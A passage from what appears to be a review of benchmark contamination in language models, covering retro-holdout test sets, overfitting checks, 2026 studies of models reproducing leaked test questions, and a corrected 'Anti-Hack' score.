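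They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had finetuned for reasoning. The finetuned versions led by an average of 27 points in the published scores, but the lead almost vanished after the practice. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions and stayed ahead.

Because this method trains on the test questions, Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of a test and scoring the other half. The scores were nearly the same. But the MuSR results show that this check is weaker than it looks, since a gain specific to one benchmark can raise scores on both halves equally.

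### Newly written test sets

Another approach is to write a new test that matches the old one and see how much lower a model scores on it. The main difficulty, as with the replacements for CIFAR, is showing that the two are equally hard. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, call such a test a retro-holdout and accept one only if it passes four checks:

1. Models from before the original test's release do equally well on both.
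2. The questions resemble one another about as much as the original questions do, by average cosine similarity.
3. A language model trained to tell old questions from new ones does no better than chance.
4. People can't pick out the new question from a group of three.

"Benchmark Inflation: Revealing LLM Performance Gaps Using Retro-Holdouts" introduces a retro-holdout, a new test set meant to be indistinguishable from the original, for part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. No language model was used to write the new questions. A classifier trained to tell them from the originals was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People given a similar task were right 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-3.5 dropped 13.1 points and GPT-4 dropped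 11.1.

Passing the checks means only that Haimes and colleagues found no significant difference. For two of the three older models in the first check, the margins were 7–8 points, so the new questions could be several points harder. Equal difficulty for weak, old models does not guarantee equal difficulty for GPT-4. The new test covers only one of TruthfulQA's categories and leaves out the questions that TruthfulQA's makers selected because GPT-3 got them wrong. The new test is valid only for models whose training data predates 2024, when parts of the test went online.

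Even a perfect retro-holdout, a new test matched to the original, would miss shallow generalisation. It plays the same role as the half of MuSR without duplicates. Olmo 3 scored almost equally on both halves after training on exact copies, so a retro-holdout would probably have shown almost no inflation despite the large gain. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues more broadly that a private test set deals with only one of at least five kinds of contamination. Its categories need work, since two outside coders who applied them often disagreed.

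### Models from 2026

In one experiment, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested current models on 89 software tasks and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. Some of these 13- and 16-point drops may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder. The experiment could not rule this out because it had no control model known to be unfamiliar with the originals.

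On 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that were in the hidden tests used for grading but not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. In a separate test, the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, and it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Choral ranges are partly conventional, so the model could have guessed them, but the difference between the two models is harder to explain by guessing.

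The strongest evidence comes from four base models. The researchers gave each one some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer word for word. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K.

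*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also proposes an Anti-Hack score, which marks every leaked question as wrong and keeps the number of questions the same. These are the averages over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
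| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. Unlike a similarity weight, this correction is specific to each model and needs no access to the training data. But it assumes that the model could not have solved any of the leaked questions without the leak, which is surely too harsh.

ERNIE's score on OpenBookQA depends heavily on how leaked questions are counted. Marking them wrong lowers the score from 98.6% to 14.2%. Leaving them out gives about 97%, because ERNIE answered nearly all of the remaining questions correctly, though these make up only 14.6% of the test. The higher figure may still be inflated, because the strict matching rule misses paraphrases and training on the leaked questions may have helped ERNIE answer the others.

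The new ranking is uncertain for the same reason. ERNIE lost 16.6 points to the correction and would need to regain 10 or 11 of them to tie with Hy3-preview. To do that, it would have to solve roughly 60–70% of the questions behind those lost points without having seen them. This is quite possible, since the other three models average about 80% on the whole suite, but only testing a version of ERNIE trained without the leaked questions could show whether it would.
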